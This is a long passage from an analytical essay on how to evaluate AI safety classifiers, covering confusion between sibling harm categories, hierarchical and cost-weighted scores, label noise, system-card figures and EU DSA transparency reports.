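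Setting penalties by hand works well with grouping categories by the operator's response. The groups show which mistakes change what the operator does, and the penalties reflect how bad each change is. Hand-set penalties are probably the best of the three remedies for most operators, because they require only a few judgments and make each one visible.

### Who should set the costs

The operator should set the penalty for each error, since the consequences depend on what it does with the label. A guard's developer can suggest defaults but usually doesn't know whether a label leads to a refusal, a review queue or a report to the authorities. The operator's lawyers can identify the content that triggers a legal duty, and its reviewers know what happens to items that reach the wrong team. For self-harm, the operator should ask people with experience of crisis support.

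A provider that counted only its own losses would give too little weight to false reports. The U.S. Code protects providers from most legal claims over the reports they make, with exceptions for misconduct, while a willful failure to report can bring a large fine. Most of the harm from a false report falls on the user whose legal content was reported.

An operator can measure some of the consequences of misrouting by taking a sample of misrouted items and checking how long they waited and how many the receiving team closed without passing on. It can also plant test items with wrong labels in its review queues and count how many the reviewers correct. A routing error adds a few minutes of work if reviewers catch nearly all of the wrong labels, but it may be almost as serious as a missed harm if they tend to trust the label.

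Other penalties require judgment. Experts could compare two errors at a time and say which is worse, much as Wang and colleagues' annotators compared the risk of two items. Those annotators matched the expected order 62% of the time when the items were one level apart and 80% when they were further apart. If judgments about errors are similarly imprecise, a few widely spaced penalties, such as 1, 5 and 20, would be easier to defend than a finely graded scale.

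Those experts might consider whether a harm is reversible, how long it lasts and who suffers it, since Khan and Prithula argue that severity depends on these factors. By these criteria, a wrong notice about weapons would be among the least severe labelling errors, because the operator can withdraw it, and an unreported case of child abuse would be among the most severe. Their argument is conceptual and concerns harms in general. It can help rank errors, but it provides no evidence on whether one is twice or twenty times as bad as another.

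## How well do current classifiers tell sibling harms apart?

The best guards have F1 scores above 90% on the sibling-harm test that Shieldstral's developers built. Language models wrote each text to fit exactly one category, which probably makes the texts easier to sort than real requests. On less tidy data, guards score much lower at identifying the type of harm. They often miss the harm entirely, and some of the labels they are scored against are doubtful.

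### One question, two harmful texts

The AI company Mistral released a guard called Shieldstral in August 2026. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that a guard trained on fixed policy labels learns only to sort content into those policies, not to reason about where a policy's boundaries lie. Mistral therefore trained Shieldstral on sets of easily confused policies and built a test of how well a guard reasons about their boundaries.

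To make a test item, a language model takes a harmless text and rewrites it twice. In an example from *Shieldstral*, the harmless text is a question about whether people can control gravity with their minds. One rewrite describes physical violence and the other a kidnapping. The guard gets the same question about both rewrites: "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?" The correct answer is yes for the violence and no for the kidnapping.

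Since both texts are harmful, a guard can't do well just by detecting harm. The developers wrote one fixed question for each of the 90 categories in their tree, from broad classes down to leaves. A second language model checked every text, and the developers discarded any text where it disagreed with the label. For the final test, they used different language models from those that produced the training data.

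Scoring works as in one-vs-all, with the sibling harm as the negative. A guard that answers yes to every harmful text gets one true positive and one false positive on each pair, for a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67. Half its answers count as errors, although a filter using it would have blocked every text.

A "no" to the violent text is also ambiguous. The guard may be treating the text as harmless or as a different type of harm, and a filter would let the text through only in the first case. The pairs also contain no safe texts, so they can't reveal false alarms.

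A wrong yes is also ambiguous, because the guard may have added a wrong label to the right one or replaced the right one. If the guard were also asked whether the kidnapping text describes a kidnapping, it might answer yes again, and violence would then be an extra label. In the worked example, labelling a Violence item as both Violence and Weapons gives a hierarchical F1 (hF) of 0.86, while labelling it only Weapons gives 0.67. On a single question, the paired test counts either error as one false positive.

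### Scores by level

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B has the highest overall F1 on this test, at 94.1%. Shieldstral, which has less than a sixth as many parameters, scores 91.3%. The larger model receives a written policy for each category and reasons at length before it answers, whereas Shieldstral answers with a single word. On the ordinary text benchmarks in the same paper, both models score 84.9%.

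The table gives F1 scores in percent for a few categories.

| Level | Category | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | Nemotron 3.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad class | Physical Harm | 55.1 | 47.0 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| Subcategory | Direct Violence | 68.4 | 62.4 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 86.4 |
| Leaf | Physical Violence | 80.1 | 55.7 | 93.3 | 93.4 | 87.8 |
| Leaf | Kidnapping | 0.0 | 63.8 | 88.8 | 94.3 | 83.0 |
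| Subcategory | Group Attacks | 31.5 | 52.0 | 94.2 | 65.0 | 93.9 |
| Subcategory | State Security | 7.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 74.4 |
| Leaf | Espionage | 41.5 | 47.6 | 92.6 | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Leaf | Terrorism | 4.8 | 55.5 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 95.3 |
| Leaf | Pornography | 18.2 | 66.5 | 92.1 | 98.8 | 96.6 |
| Leaf | Erotic Content | 19.6 | 30.3 | 65.3 | 96.4 | 94.2 |

Llama Guard 4 scored 0 for Kidnapping, but it may have flagged the kidnapping texts under another category, because its fixed list doesn't include kidnapping. WildGuard's developers trained it on data labeled only as harmful or harmless. Its 66.5% for Pornography is almost exactly what a guard would get by answering yes to both texts in every pair, if the two halves are equally large.

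A classifier can score well overall but poorly on a pair of sibling categories. The model gpt-oss-safeguard-20B has the highest overall score on the test, but it gets only 65.0% on Group Attacks and 68.2% on its sibling, Individual Attacks. Both scores are close to what a classifier would get by always answering yes, so the model may be labeling most attacks as both kinds. An operator who needs to separate hate speech from personal insults would do better with Shieldstral, despite its lower overall score.

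More specific categories aren't consistently harder to classify. Shieldstral does well on Espionage and Terrorism but scores only 74.4% on their parent, State Security. This may be because "State Security" describes what is under threat rather than a harm. The comparison also changes with the level, since a classifier has to tell Terrorism from Espionage at the leaf level but State Security from Election Integrity at the parent level.

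Small differences between rows may not be meaningful. One subcategory of property crime had only one test item, so the developers left out its scores.

### Where the training gain came from

The developers measured the effect of each training stage on a separate validation set. Without safety training, the underlying model output "no" for every example. Training on public datasets raised F1 to 61.1%, and adding generated texts that contrast sibling harms raised it to 84.4%. However, the precision and recall figures suggest that this second gain came from something other than the model learning to distinguish siblings.

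The untrained model's accuracy was 37.8%. Since it always answered no, about 37.8% of the correct answers must be no and 62.2% must be yes. A model that always answered yes would have a precision of 62.2% and a recall of 100%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.622 / (1 + 0.622) = 0.767

That beats the model trained on public data by more than 15 points, without distinguishing anything.

The same shares give a rough estimate of how often each model wrongly answers yes to a sibling text. Out of 1,000 validation items, about 622 show the target harm and 378 show the sibling. With the generated data, the model finds 95.0% of the 622, or 591. Its precision is 75.9%, so it must answer yes about 779 times. About 188 of those answers are wrong, which means it answers yes to about half of the sibling texts.

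| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sibling texts wrongly accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 62.2% | 100% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 8% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | 50% |
| Final merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 12% |

(The accuracies of the trained models imply a slightly higher share of yes answers, about 64%, which would change the last column by three points at most.)

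The generated data therefore raised F1 by making the model answer yes far more often. The model became much worse at rejecting sibling harms, although the data was meant to improve this. This may be because each generated text came with several questions whose answer was yes, about the target and each of its ancestors, but only one whose answer was no, about the sibling.

The developers fixed most of the problem by merging the weights of the two trained models, along with a small contribution from a general instruction-following model. The merged model accepts about an eighth of the sibling texts instead of half, and still finds 86% of the targets. Merging raised F1 by only 4.3 points because F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers. Accuracy, which does count them, rose from 77.6% to 86.1%.

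Training the model to separate siblings also slightly lowered its F1 on validation data from Aegis 2.0, from 88.5% to 87.1% after the developers added the generated texts. Merging then raised it to 88.0%.

### Texts written to fit one category

Real harms overlap more than the harms in this test. The developers told the language model to exclude every term related to the target from the sibling text. A kidnapping text should therefore not mention violence, although a real kidnapping plan might well involve force. A guard could get many of these pairs right from vocabulary alone. The second language model then removed texts it classified as mislabeled, which probably included many of the borderline ones.

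Scores may also be low because some of the test's labels are debatable. The tree puts Kidnapping under Physical Harm, but the correct answer for the kidnapping text is that it describes no deliberate physical harm, which many people would dispute. The test also treats pornography as clearly not erotic content, which is similarly odd. Nemotron 3.5 scores 92.1% on Pornography but only 65.3% on Erotic Content, possibly because it loses points for classifying pornographic texts as erotic too, which would be a reasonable answer.

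The developers needed sibling categories that don't overlap so that a text from one could serve as a negative example for another. This is a sensible way to test whether a guard follows a precise boundary, but it is less informative about how the guard would handle a message that fits both categories, such as a threat to kidnap and beat someone. According to the guard's model card, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, some noise and bias remain in the synthetic and public data after filtering.

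It would help to keep the texts the two language models disagreed about, have people label them, and report guards' scores on them separately. A guard that scores well on the clean pairs and badly on the disputed texts has learned the definitions but not how to apply them to mixed content.

### Recognizing a type and catching the harm

A guard can be good at telling harms apart and still miss many of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B leads Shieldstral's paired test, but it caught only 24.9% of the unsafe texts in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, ranking thirteenth of 14 guards.

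The two results are compatible because the tests set different tasks. The paired test gives the model a precise question about one harm. Harsh and colleagues took 85% of their texts from a collection of everyday toxic language, which they labelled with scores from an automated toxicity tool. The model flagged 61% of the texts about suicide and self-harm but only 9% of the profanity. A guard built to follow written policies may not flag swearing unless a policy forbids it, so the low recall could partly reflect a mismatch between the labels and the model's definition of unsafe text.

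Recall also varies widely between related harms, even for a single guard. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of violent content but 21% of threats. DuoGuard, a much smaller model, caught 76% of harassment and 24% of threats. Overall recall can therefore look acceptable while a guard misses most of one harm, though these figures don't show whether guards confuse one type with another. An operator worried about threats would care more about the missed threats than about whether the guard labels the ones it catches "harassment".

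### Merging siblings doesn't solve the problem

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) suggests that confusion between siblings is not the main reason for low type scores. If it were, merging the siblings should raise those scores a lot. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues merged twelve hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, into seven categories. They put violence and weapons in one category, and sexual content, sexual crimes and child sexual abuse material in another.

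The researchers used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts, then trained smaller models to reproduce its labels. They tested all the models on separate prompts whose labels came from existing benchmarks. On the main test set of 1,176 prompts, macro-F1 ranged only from 0.44 to 0.56 across models with 4 million to 8 billion parameters. A simple classifier that uses only the words and character sequences in a prompt scored 0.53, higher than any of the small neural networks.

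Every model was far more likely to mislabel a harmful prompt as safe than to assign it to the wrong harm category. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled 26% of the full set of harmful prompts as safe (1,520 of 5,761). These guards' errors are therefore more like classifier A's than B's or C's.

Harmful advice was the weakest category on the full benchmark, with an F1 of about 0.20. Models found only about 14% of these prompts and labelled most of the others as safe or as illicit acts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, which covers bad medical, legal and financial advice but also advice on committing harmful acts. They argue that the second kind isn't a separate harm, because "advice" describes the form of the request rather than its subject. A request for advice on money laundering would then belong with other requests about money laundering.

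The shared weakness of large and small models is weaker evidence for this because the models were not trained independently. The small models were trained on Llama Guard 3 8B's labels, so they would inherit its blind spots whatever the definition. The other large model, Llama Guard 3 1B, comes from the same family. The researchers also converted the benchmarks' own categories into their seven without checking the results against human judgment, and mistakes in that conversion would lower every model's score.

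The definition is still a plausible cause, since models split the category's prompts between two sensible alternatives. A simple check would be to have people label a few hundred of the prompts using the seven definitions. If they also label many of the advice prompts as illicit acts, a better model won't fix the score.

### How far people agree

We can't expect a classifier to distinguish types of harm that trained people can't tell apart. There is less evidence on how well people agree about the type of harm than about whether content is harmful, but the way researchers build their labels gives some indication.

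For the SemEval-2023 sexism data, Kirk and colleagues had three of 19 trained annotators label each post. If the three disagreed about whether a post was sexist, an expert decided. For the four categories and the eleven finer types, an expert decided only when no two annotators agreed. A post could therefore enter the test set as a descriptive attack even though one of the three annotators had chosen a different type. The finer labels required less agreement, so a larger share of them may be disputable. The researchers released every annotator's labels, so readers can calculate agreement separately for each level.

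They also checked how often the labels were wrong at the easiest level, where posts are labelled sexist or not sexist. Of the 4,000 test posts, 162 were misclassified by all ten of the best systems. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of these and concluded that 24 had the wrong label, nine of them in a grey area. At the same rate, the full 162 would include about 39 wrong labels, or 1% of the test set. Some of the posts that at least one system got right may also be mislabelled, but wrong labels don't seem common enough to affect the binary scores much.

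The finer types caused more confusion, and not mainly between siblings. The best systems often confused descriptive attacks on women with claims about innate gender differences. Both rely on stereotypes, but the first belongs to the category Derogation and the second to Animosity. The systems also confused aggressive attacks with casual slurs, which are split between the same two categories. In a tree with "sexist" above the four categories, each of these mistakes has an hF of 0.33, while a confusion between siblings has 0.67. A score based on the tree penalizes these mistakes heavily, although they involve some of the most similar posts in the dataset. Kirk and colleagues caution that the types' uneven sizes may also explain some of the pattern.

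Ghosh and colleagues report 74% agreement for Aegis 2.0, but that figure doesn't separate agreement on verdicts from agreement on categories. To label the assistant's replies, they asked three language models to judge each one and took a majority vote on whether it was safe, but they kept every harm category that any of the three had named. A reply could therefore carry a category that only one judge had named. If a guard named only the category on which all three agreed, an exact-match score would count its answer as incomplete.

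### How label noise limits the score

Disagreement about siblings limits the score of even a perfect classifier. Suppose the annotators in the worked example gave 5 items from each harmful leaf the label of its sibling. A classifier that identified every item correctly would appear to make 20 sibling confusions and would score the same as classifier B, with an F1 of 0.90 on each leaf. The binary score would stay at 1.00 because nobody mistook harmful content for safe content.

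For a choice between two siblings, let *a* be the classifier's true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. If their errors are independent, the classifier matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

| True accuracy | Measured, 5% wrong labels | Measured, 10% wrong labels | Measured, 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
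| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |

Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between classifiers. If 20% of labels are wrong, a true gap of 5 points appears as 3, which is hard to detect with a small test set.

Agreement between annotators gives an estimate of *e*. If two annotators independently choose the wrong sibling with probability *e*, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). Agreement of 74% would then mean that each was wrong about 15% of the time. Taking the majority of three annotators would reduce wrong labels to about 6%, so a perfect classifier could score about 94%. This only illustrates what 74% could mean, because the Aegis 2.0 figure doesn't measure agreement between siblings.

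Majority votes help less when annotators make the same mistakes. If a guideline doesn't specify whether a threat to kidnap someone is Kidnapping or Violent Threats, all three annotators may choose the same arbitrary label. A classifier trained on their labels could learn this convention and score above the limit in the table, while one that follows the written definitions would lose points.

Label noise of this size can't account for every low score. Even with 20% wrong labels, a perfect classifier would score 80% on a choice between two siblings, well above the best macro-F1 of 0.56 on the eleven types of sexism. Rare types and real errors must explain much of that gap. The top score on Shieldstral's test is 94.1%, so a few points of label noise could account for most of the remaining 5.9 points.

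The simplest safeguard is to publish human agreement for each pair of siblings next to the classifier's score. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of items. If one such annotator labeled the test set, a classifier that scored 82% would be as accurate as the annotator. Reading that score as an 18% error rate would overstate the true rate of 10% by almost a factor of two.

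## How does the choice of score change a reported safety result?

In the worked example, classifier A labels 20 of the 200 harmful items as Safe, B gives the same 20 the label of a sibling category, and C gives them a label from the other branch. The table lists their results from earlier sections.

| Score | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-label accuracy | 98% | 98% | 98% | All tie |
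| Binary recall | 90% | 100% | 100% | B and C, then A |
| Macro-F1 over the four harms | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | A, then B and C |
| Pooled hF | 0.9710 | 0.9857 | 0.9714 | B, C, A |
| Pooled hF, no Unsafe node | 0.975 | 0.983 | 0.967 | B, A, C |
| Per-item hF | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.987 | B, C, A |
| ICM (bits per item) | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.00 | B, C, A |
| Total path length (lower is better) | 80 | 40 | 80 | B, then A and C |
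| Total from the cost matrix (lower is better) | 200 | 20 | 40 | B, C, A |

B beats or ties C on every score, so the choice of score mostly affects the rank of A, the classifier that lets harmful requests through. A ranks first on macro-F1, second on pooled hF if the tree has no Unsafe node, and last on several other scores.

How far A trails B also depends on the score. The gap is 10 percentage points on binary recall but only 0.013 on per-item hF. A developer could truthfully advertise A as 98% accurate, with a hierarchical F1 of 0.98, without mentioning that it misses one in ten harmful requests.

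### How many wrong types equal one miss?

A, B and C make the same number of errors, but real guards usually don't. Suppose classifier D misses 5 of the 200 harmful items and gives 60 others a sibling's label. Classifier E misses 15 and labels everything else correctly. Neither raises a false alarm. If a miss costs *m* and a sibling confusion costs *s*, D is better when

5*m* + 60*s* < 15*m*

which simplifies to *m* > 6*s*. D is therefore better only if a miss costs more than six sibling confusions. Each score implies its own answer to that question.

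| Score | D | E | Better | Sibling confusions that equal one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-label accuracy | 93.5% | 98.5% | E | 1 |
| Total path length | 140 | 60 | E | 2 |
| Pooled hF | 0.950 | 0.978 | E | About 2 |
| Per-item hF | 0.975 | 0.985 | E | 3 |
| ICM (bits per item) | 0.90 | 0.99 | E | About 3 |
| Total from the cost matrix | 110 | 150 | D | 10 |
| Binary recall | 97.5% | 92.5% | D | No number is enough |

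E does better than D on every tree-based score, although it misses three times as much harm. The figure for per-item hF is the number of nodes in a leaf's set, which would be four in Shieldstral's tree with an Unsafe node added. If each leaf had seven nodes, D would score higher, 0.986 to 0.985, with no change in either classifier's verdicts.

Readers also cannot tell from a single hF which errors produced it. D's per-item hF is 0.975. Classifiers whose only errors were 25 missed harms, 75 sibling confusions, or 25 false alarms would all get the same score. Their miss rates range from 0% to 12.5%.

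### Splitting and merging categories

A macro-average weights every category equally, so splitting one category into five gives it five times the weight of any other. This can reverse the ranking of two classifiers even when the score counts only missed harm. In Harsh and colleagues' tests on eight kinds of harm, EthicalEye caught 92% of the profanity but 19% of the violence, while GuardReasoner caught 19% of the profanity and 88% of the violence. The table averages their recall in four ways.

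| How the average counts harm | EthicalEye | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per harmful text | 60% | 51% |
| One vote per category, eight categories | 54% | 58% |
| The same, with Profanity split into five | 67% | 45% |
| The same, with Violence split into five | 42% | 68% |

The last two rows are hypothetical and assume that each new category has the same recall as the category it was split from. A benchmark's designers could make either classifier win just by choosing which harm to split into more categories.

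Merging siblings has a different effect, because confusions between them no longer count as errors. If the worked example had only two harm types, Physical harm and Sexual abuse, D's 60 sibling confusions would all count as correct. Its exact-label accuracy would rise from 93.5% to 99.5%, ahead of E's 98.5%, even though D would be no better at separating child sexual abuse from adult content.

Developers sometimes change their categories between reports. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the appendix to Anthropic's system card (its report on a model's safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three changes from earlier cards. Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split disordered eating from suicide and self-harm, and merged child grooming and sexualization into one evaluation. If an overall score weights each category equally, self-harm and disordered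 eating now count as two categories instead of one, while the two kinds of child exploitation count as one.

Mythos Preview gave a harmless response to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. That difference means the share of harmful responses nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The comparison is fair if both models took the same revised tests. A reader who compares overall figures from two different system cards can't tell a change in the model from a change in the categories.

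OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes tests of the two models as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against. One row of the results merges threatening harassment, hate, threatening hate and extremist propaganda, and the smaller model gave acceptable answers to 97.7% of those requests. On a harder test set, OpenAI lists similar categories separately, and the same model's scores range from 77.8% for threatening harassment to 92.1% for extremism. The harder questions could explain the lower scores, but a combined row would have hidden the 14-point spread.

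### How much of the test set is safe

Adding safe content raises any score that counts correct Safe labels. With 9,800 safe items instead of 800, A would still miss 10% of the harmful items, but its accuracy would rise from 98% to 99.8% and its pooled hF from 0.971 to 0.996. On this larger set, a classifier that labelled everything Safe would have an accuracy of 98% and a pooled hF of 0.96.

Binary F1 leaves out correct Safe labels, but it still depends on the share of safe content in the test set, because more safe content means more opportunities for false alarms. Harsh and colleagues varied the toxicity-score cutoff that decides which of their everyday texts count as harmful. At a cutoff of 0.3, 91% of the whole test set counts as harmful, compared with 25% at 0.7. The table gives the F1 scores of the five guards with the highest overall recall.

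| Guard | F1, cutoff 0.3 | F1, cutoff 0.5 | F1, cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| WildGuard | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| MD-Judge | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The F1 ranking at a cutoff of 0.7 is the exact reverse of the ranking at 0.3, although Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as stable. Qwen Guard does have the highest recall at every cutoff. It flags the most texts, which helps its F1 ranking when nearly all the texts are harmful and hurts it when most are safe. Part of the reversal may come from the borderline texts, which change from harmful to safe as the cutoff rises.

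### Leaderboards and system cards

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, leads with an average F1 over three datasets. Each dataset has equal weight, so the 450 prompts in XSTest count as much as the 5,083 in ToxicChat. More than half of the XSTest prompts are safe requests that contain alarming words, so wrongly flagging such requests has a large effect on the average.

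The comparison also charts recall and specificity separately, so a reader can see how much harm each guard misses overall. It advises buyers that recall on the harms in their own field matters more than average F1. That is good advice, but the charts break results down by dataset, so a child safety team can't look up recall on child exploitation.

Harsh and colleagues come closer to what such a team needs. They rank guards by recall and publish miss rates for each harm, such as Qwen Guard's 2% for violence and 27% for threats. But a recall ranking needs the false-alarm rate beside it, because a guard that flagged everything would come first. On this test set, where 55% of the texts are harmful, that guard would also have an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 real guards.

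System cards for chatbots usually report unsafe responses and needless refusals separately. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. When both rates improve, the new model is better overall however the two errors are weighted. It could still be worse on one type of harm, which the overall rates would not show.

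Some cards arrange their results mainly by the kind of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts, users under 18, attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules, and mental health. Results like these describe the chatbot's behavior but don't measure a guard's miss rate, since a chatbot may refuse a harmful request that its guard let through.

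### What platforms must report in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the template, in which platforms must give the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system, such as a classifier. Platforms may break these figures down by medium, such as text or video, and the largest platforms must also break them down by official EU language.

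The template doesn't include accuracy by type of harm, but it has a two-level list of illegal content that platforms use to count the notices they receive. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) notes that readers can now compare the number of moderation decisions in areas such as scams and the protection of minors. Those counts don't show how many decisions had the right category, or how much harmful content in the same area the platform missed.

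*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first transparency reports in the new format from eight large platforms, covering the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated system but only 52% recall. The system's miss rate, the share of violating test content it failed to detect, is 1 minus recall, or 48%.

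The three figures also allow a rough check on the test set. If a platform calculated all of them from the same items, then

share of violating items = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The last column of the table is the share of items with any error divided by the total number of misses and false alarms per violating item. These ratios are approximate because some platforms appear to have rounded their figures.

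| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

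YouTube's accuracy is almost exactly what a system that never flagged anything would get on the same items. This doesn't necessarily mean that YouTube left nearly all violating content online, because the template asks about "automatically removed content", and YouTube may have counted content as missed if a person made the final decision to remove it.

The high implied shares for Pinterest, X and TikTok suggest that they tested their systems mostly on content that people or software had already singled out. Recall on such a sample is little evidence of how well a system catches harm that nobody noticed. A system with Snapchat's precision and recall would have an accuracy of at least nearly 90%, so Snapchat's figures probably come from different samples or calculations. Ranking these platforms by accuracy, or even by recall, would be a mistake.

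Appeals don't show how much legitimate content a platform removes, because many users never appeal. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy looks at a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled, to 66.6 million, and successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta removed more legitimate content than before, but doesn't show how much. The same caution applies to the European Commission's figure that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed.

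Appeals provide even less information about missed harm, since they usually come from people whose content a platform restricted. The template counts complaints about a platform's decision not to act on a notice, but someone has to see the content and report it first.

The most useful entry for missed harm may be in the descriptive part of the template, where platforms must give a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. This measure covers harm that got past both software and human moderators, so it doesn't isolate the classifier's mistakes. The template also doesn't require platforms to break it down by type of harm.

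### A minimal report

A useful report on a safety classifier could fit on one page. It would contain:

1. the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, with the number of items behind each, and the miss rate for each harm;
2. the share of detected harms with the right label at each level of the tree;
3. the number of confusions for a short list of critical pairs, in each direction;
4. the tree, the decision rule and any cost values used;
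5. the average cost over a range of cost ratios.

The first three items would look like this for the five classifiers, assuming that D's sibling confusions are spread evenly over the four harms.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | 10% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| False alarms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right broad class, among detected harms | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
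| Right leaf, among detected harms | 100% | 90% | 90% | 69% | 100% |
| Child sexual abuse labelled as adult content | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

D misses a third as much harm as E, but it labels 15 of 50 items of child sexual abuse as adult content. An operator that blocks everything harmful without reviewing it might choose D, while one with a legal duty to report child sexual abuse would have good reason to hesitate.

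The type scores should be reported with the miss rate. If a classifier detects only blatant cases, its type scores may be high because those cases are easier to categorize. A scores 100% at both levels because the 20 hardest items, which it missed, are excluded from the calculation. Dividing by all harmful items instead would count each miss as a wrong type and again combine the two errors in one score.

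The item counts matter because tests often contain few examples of each harm. With 200 harmful items, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 6% for D's miss rate of 2.5% and about 5% to 12% for E's 7.5%. For a single harm with 50 items, the intervals would be wider.

Results from Harsh and colleagues show why it is worth publishing scores for a range of miss-to-false-alarm weights. The table below applies the miss and false-alarm rates implied by their precision and recall to 1,000 texts, of which 5% are harmful. A false alarm has a weight of 1, and a miss has a weight of 10, 30 or 100.

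| Guard | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Total cost, miss = 10 | Total cost, miss = 30 | Total cost, miss = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 55% | 12% | 386 | 931 | 2,838 |
| Nemotron Safety | 23% | 31% | 410 | 638 | 1,434 |
| Qwen Guard | 16% | 46% | 517 | 677 | 1,239 |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Flag nothing | 100% | 0% | 500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |

Each of the three guards has the lowest penalty of all 14 at one of the ratios. ShieldGemma has the lowest when a miss counts 10 times as much as a false alarm, even though it misses more than half the harm, because false alarms on the 950 safe texts make up most of the other guards' penalties. At that ratio, Qwen Guard, which leads the published ranking by recall, has a slightly higher penalty than using no guard.

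These totals depend on the error rates measured on the benchmark. All of its safe texts come from one collection of everyday toxic language, so false-alarm rates on ordinary requests could be much lower. Each guard also ran with a single decision rule. Setting a new threshold for each cost ratio would probably lower the totals and might change which guards score best. When a miss costs 100, flagging everything has a lower total than any of the 14 guards, so either that ratio is too high or the guards aren't good enough to use.
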